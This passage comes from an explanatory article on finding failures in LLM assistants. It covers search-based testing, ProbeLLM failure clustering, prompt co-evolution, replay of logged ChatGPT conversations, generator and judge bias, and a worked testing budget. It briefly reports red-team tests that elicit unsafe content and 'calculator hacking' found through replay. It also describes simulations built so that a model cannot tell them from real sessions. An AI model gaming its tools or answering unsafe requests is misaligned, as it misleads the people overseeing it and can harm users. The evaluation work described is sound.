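5. It tests messages for the new combinations, keeps the worst-scoring combinations and goes back to step 4 until time runs out.

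Suppose the retailer's assistant scores 0.5 on a Polish message about returns that contains several typos, and 0.4 on an angry English message about gift cards. Swapping the topics produces a Polish message about gift cards that contains several typos. If the reply to this new message scores 0.1, the next round will contain more messages like it. A pass-or-fail score would be less useful because it wouldn't show which of two passing messages came closer to failing.

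Sorokin and colleagues sent requests for unsafe content to six language models and tested two assistants that recommend restaurants and other places to drivers, one using public Yelp data and the other a BMW system. Each run lasted two or three hours and included about 1,000 tests. The researchers compared the search with random combinations, with covering arrays for any four features and, in the safety tests, with an earlier tool called ASTRAL.

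In the safety tests, 27% (GPT-5-Chat) to 80% (Mistral 7B) of the search's inputs produced an unsafe answer, on average 2.2 times the share for the best alternative. With the driving assistants, 24% to 39% of inputs caused failures, about 2.5 times as many as with the alternatives. Covering more combinations gave little benefit in the safety tests, where the covering arrays did about as well as random combinations.

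A search can also return many versions of the same failure. When the failures from all the methods were grouped into clusters, random testing reached more clusters than the search on four of the six models in the safety tests, despite finding fewer failures. For DeepSeek-V3, random testing reached 89% of the clusters and the search reached 79%. The search did slightly better on GPT-5-Chat, the model with the fewest failures, reaching 98% of the clusters compared with 96% for random testing.

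The search depends heavily on its judge. The judge's F1 score, which would be 1 if it flagged every real failure and nothing else, was 0.79 on safety and 0.71 on the driving assistants' replies. Since the program searches for inputs with low scores, it will also collect inputs that the judge scores too low by mistake. The definition of failure was also broad. Long-windedness counted for 30% of the score for a driving assistant's reply, and any score below 0.75 was a failure. If the scale for each part runs from 0 to 1, a relevant but very wordy reply would score 0.70 and count as a failure, as would a reply that invented a restaurant.

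### Probing for kinds of failure

Failures are easier to repair once developers know which ones share a cause. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for groups of related failures. The tool starts with benchmark questions that a model got wrong and builds a tree of new questions from them. At each step, it either writes a question on a topic unlike those it has covered or makes a small change to an existing question, such as replacing a name.

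To decide which question to build on, the tool gives each candidate v below a question u a score:

Score = (failures from v / tries from v) + β × √(ln(tries from u) / tries from v)

The first part favours questions whose variants often fail, while the second favours questions with few tries so far. The constant β sets the balance between them. Suppose 20 of the 24 tries from u went through one branch, with ten failures, and four went through another, with one failure. If β is 1, the first branch scores 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 and the second scores 0.25 + 0.89 = 1.14. The tool explores the second branch next, although a smaller share of its tries failed.

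A language model then describes each error, and the tool groups failures by the similarity of both the question and the error. Two chemistry questions can therefore fall into different groups if the tested model made different mistakes on them. The tool then uses another prompt to have a language model describe what the failures in a group have in common. This prompt includes typical failures from the group. To help show where the weakness stops, it also includes failures at the edge of the group alongside similar questions that the tested model got right.

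Huang and colleagues applied the same grouping to failures on existing benchmarks:

| Tested model | Groups from benchmarks | Average failures per group | Groups from ProbeLLM | Average failures per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

Each method's groups contain about 240 Llama failures in total, so ProbeLLM didn't find more groups just by collecting more failures. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and regrouped them, few groups contained failures from both. But small changes to a failed question produce many near-copies, which tend to form small, tight groups. Some of the 19 groups may therefore come from the way ProbeLLM writes questions. Depending on the model, about a third to a half of the failures ProbeLLM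 found didn't fit into any group.

To check that failures are genuine, ProbeLLM uses only questions with a verifiable answer, and the model that writes them can search the web and run Python code to find that answer. Human reviewers judged that 93.6% of the questions were answerable, 96.4% were unambiguous, and 93.6% had a correct stored answer. They also agreed with every automatic verdict they checked.

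A 6.4% error rate in the stored answers matters more as models improve. GPT-5.2 failed an average of 29% of ProbeLLM's questions. If 6.4% of the questions had wrong stored answers and GPT-5.2 answered that 6.4% correctly, about 22% (6.4/29) of its recorded failures would be false. For GPT-3.5, which failed 75%, the share would be about 9%.

A run of 500 questions cost less than $50. One group of GPT-5.2's failures was about a narrow topic in spectroscopy, which the retailer's customers are unlikely to raise. But the tool can start from any prompts, so the developers could begin with the six items their assistant fails. The tool would be less suitable for open-ended requests, such as asking which kettle to buy for someone whose hands shake.

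### Growing the test set while editing instructions

Both of these tools need a definition of failure before they start. In the workflow that *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* proposes, developers work out the definition as they go:

1. A language model proposes inputs that the application might handle wrongly under its current instructions.
2. The developer marks a wrong output and writes down why it is wrong.
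3. The model writes three similar inputs, and the developer labels the results to see whether the same reason applies.
4. The model suggests a change to the instructions, which the developer can accept, edit or reject.
5. The system adds the labelled inputs to the test set and runs the whole set again.

Sixteen people, recruited through mailing lists for university students in South Korea, tried both this workflow and a plain prompt editor, in an order that varied between participants. They had up to ten minutes with each system to write instructions for a comment moderation filter, once for a campus forum and once for restaurant reviews. With the workflow, 93 test examples (51.9%) exposed failures, compared with 23 (26.7%) with the editor.

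Step 3 of the workflow deliberately creates near-copies of a known failure, so one gap in the instructions can produce four failing examples. Participants also complained that the generated examples resembled each other. The workflow therefore didn't necessarily reveal four times as many weaknesses.

Comments from outside the test sets give better evidence that the workflow helped. Each participant labelled 20 real comments for each task, and the researchers compared these labels with the filter's decisions under the participant's final instructions. The average F1 score was 0.69 with the workflow and 0.56 with the editor, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). The editor lacked both the generated examples and the suggested edits, so the study can't show which of them made the difference. A support assistant's replies are also harder to label than a filter's yes-or-no decisions.

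### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's replay experiments, in which a new model rewrites the last reply in logged conversations, are the largest published test of real traffic as a source of test inputs. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT models released between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast of how often a behaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of about 7 or 15.

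For GPT-5.4, replay beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Replay therefore helps most when a new version behaves differently from the old one, which is when the retailer most needs a warning.

Replaying logged conversations through a new model can also reveal failures that nobody had listed. Williams and colleagues used a program to search the new replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour, and found that this would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. The behaviour was new in that model, so searching the old logs alone would not have found it. They showed this in hindsight, for one fairly common behaviour, so it is limited evidence that replay would reveal the next unexpected failure.

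Replaying an assistant that takes actions is harder, because the candidate model could issue real refunds during the test. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. It then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. With a basic imitation, the third model chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could see the original tool results, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only versions of the live services. OpenAI later ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as its Sol model.

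Replay raises privacy concerns because it reuses messages that people wrote for another purpose. OpenAI removed identifying details automatically, used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and published only aggregate results. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Anthropic analysed samples of about 250,000 conversations for each of several outside research groups. It also excluded business customers, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the plans.

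These exclusions leave gaps in coverage. If the retailer left out messages with attachments, it would never replay one with a photo of a broken kettle. Removing personal details can also spoil a test, since an assistant can't look up an order if the order number is missing.

Public conversations such as those in WildChat avoid some of these problems, but Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The retailer would have a bigger problem, because general chats contain few questions about its policies.

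### Why a search's hit rate is not a failure rate

The share of tests that fail depends on how the tests are produced. In an experiment for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, a language model wrote comments for a moderation filter in three ways, and rule-based programs checked the filter's judgments. The filter failed on 3.1% of the comments when the model wrote typical ones, 49.7% when it tried to make the filter fail, and 63.5% when it used the paper's workflow. Even the 3.1% doesn't estimate the failure rate in real traffic, because a model rather than users wrote the "typical" comments.

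ProbeLLM's results also depended on which model wrote the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the questions written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 56% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B, so neither figure measures how often Gemini fails in general.

When a random sample includes extra hazard requests, developers can correct its hit rate by reweighting. They can't do this for a search, because nobody knows how likely the program was to produce a message that it evolved over 30 rounds.

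Random traffic gives a fair estimate of the failure rate, but most of the testing goes to requests that the assistant handles well. Even with its very large samples, OpenAI doesn't expect its replay experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If customers send a problematic combination once in 10,000 requests, the retailer's random sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including it. A search might find it within an hour if the features in the combination are on the developers' list.

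### Unrealistic inputs and shared blind spots

A search can drift towards messages that nobody would send. Sorokin and colleagues had 50 generated requests for the driving assistants reviewed by two experts, who rated an average of 93.5% as valid. But this review tested the message generator before the search, so it doesn't show how realistic the messages were after many rounds of selection. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* uses a similar approach to test models on images, and its program's alterations made the average prompt about 17 times as long.

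The developers can check for this by mixing 50 messages from the search with 50 from the logs and asking a support agent to pick out the generated ones. If the agent picks nearly all of them, the search is probably producing messages too unlike those real customers send. An odd message can still reveal a real fault, but the developers should look for a more ordinary message that triggers the same fault before they spend a week repairing it.

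Generators can also have the same gaps and errors as the model they test. Suppose the retailer's return period starts on delivery, but both the assistant and the generator count it from the day of the order. The generator writes a question with the wrong date as its stored answer, the assistant gives the same date, and the test passes. If the generator has never encountered a kind of request, such as trading in an old electric bicycle, it may not write a question about it.

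Using a generator from another company may help, but differences between generators are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of ProbeLLM's questions from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 46% of those from Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's questions may have exposed more of GPT-5.2's weaknesses, or more of them may have had wrong reference answers.

The same concern applies to judges. Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to compare the behaviour of 15 models from four companies, and acknowledge that it might favour other OpenAI models. The ranking of the models hardly changed with a second judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. Real requests and policies checked by staff don't depend on a generator's training data, so they are a better safeguard than adding another model.

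### One week with 1,000 graded outputs

Suppose the retailer can afford to grade 1,000 outputs this week, which would take a person about 17 hours at one a minute. It has a new version of the assistant to release. The developers could divide the budget like this:

| Part | Outputs | Example result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 400 (200 items with each version) | Nine items break and one improves | The new version does worse on these items |
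| Random traffic | 400 | 12 failures | A failure rate of about 3% |
| Search | 150 | 40 failures with seven causes | These seven faults exist |
| Follow-up on one cause | 50 | Ten failures | How many customers that fault affects |

On the fixed set, the score falls from 97% to 93%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02. The developers should read the nine broken items before the release.

**Random traffic.** The developers run 400 random requests from last week through the new version, using simulated tools so that no real refunds go out. Twelve fail, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 1.6% to 5.2%, or roughly 800 to 2,600 bad answers a day. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, there is about a 67% chance that it won't appear in the sample.

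Spending the entire budget on random traffic would have limited benefit. With 30 failures in 1,000 requests, the interval for the failure rate would be 2.0% to 4.3%, and the sample would still have about a 37% chance of missing the one-in-1,000 fault. The developers would also have no comparison with the old version.

A model judge has to grade these 150 outputs as the search runs, because each round's scores determine the next messages. A person then checks the failures it flags, discards the false ones and groups the rest by the repair they need. In this example, 40 real failures remain, with seven causes. The 27% hit rate is useful only for deciding whether to continue the search.

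One cause is that the assistant misreads Polish messages about gift cards when they contain typos. A program scans last week's 350,000 logged requests and finds 1,400 such messages, or 200 a day. In a follow-up, the developers check a random sample of 50, and the assistant fails on ten. This suggests that it gives about 40 bad answers a day to such messages, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 70. The developers found the fault through the search, but they needed the logs to estimate how common it was.

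After repairing the fault, the retailer can add one or two of the failed messages to the fixed set to catch the fault if a later version brings it back. The next estimate of the failure rate needs a new random sample. The division of the budget can also change from week to week. If there is no new version to compare, the 400 outputs for the fixed set could go to search and follow-up. Before a launch there is no traffic to sample, so the retailer could use the random sample's share for questions from staff or trial customers.
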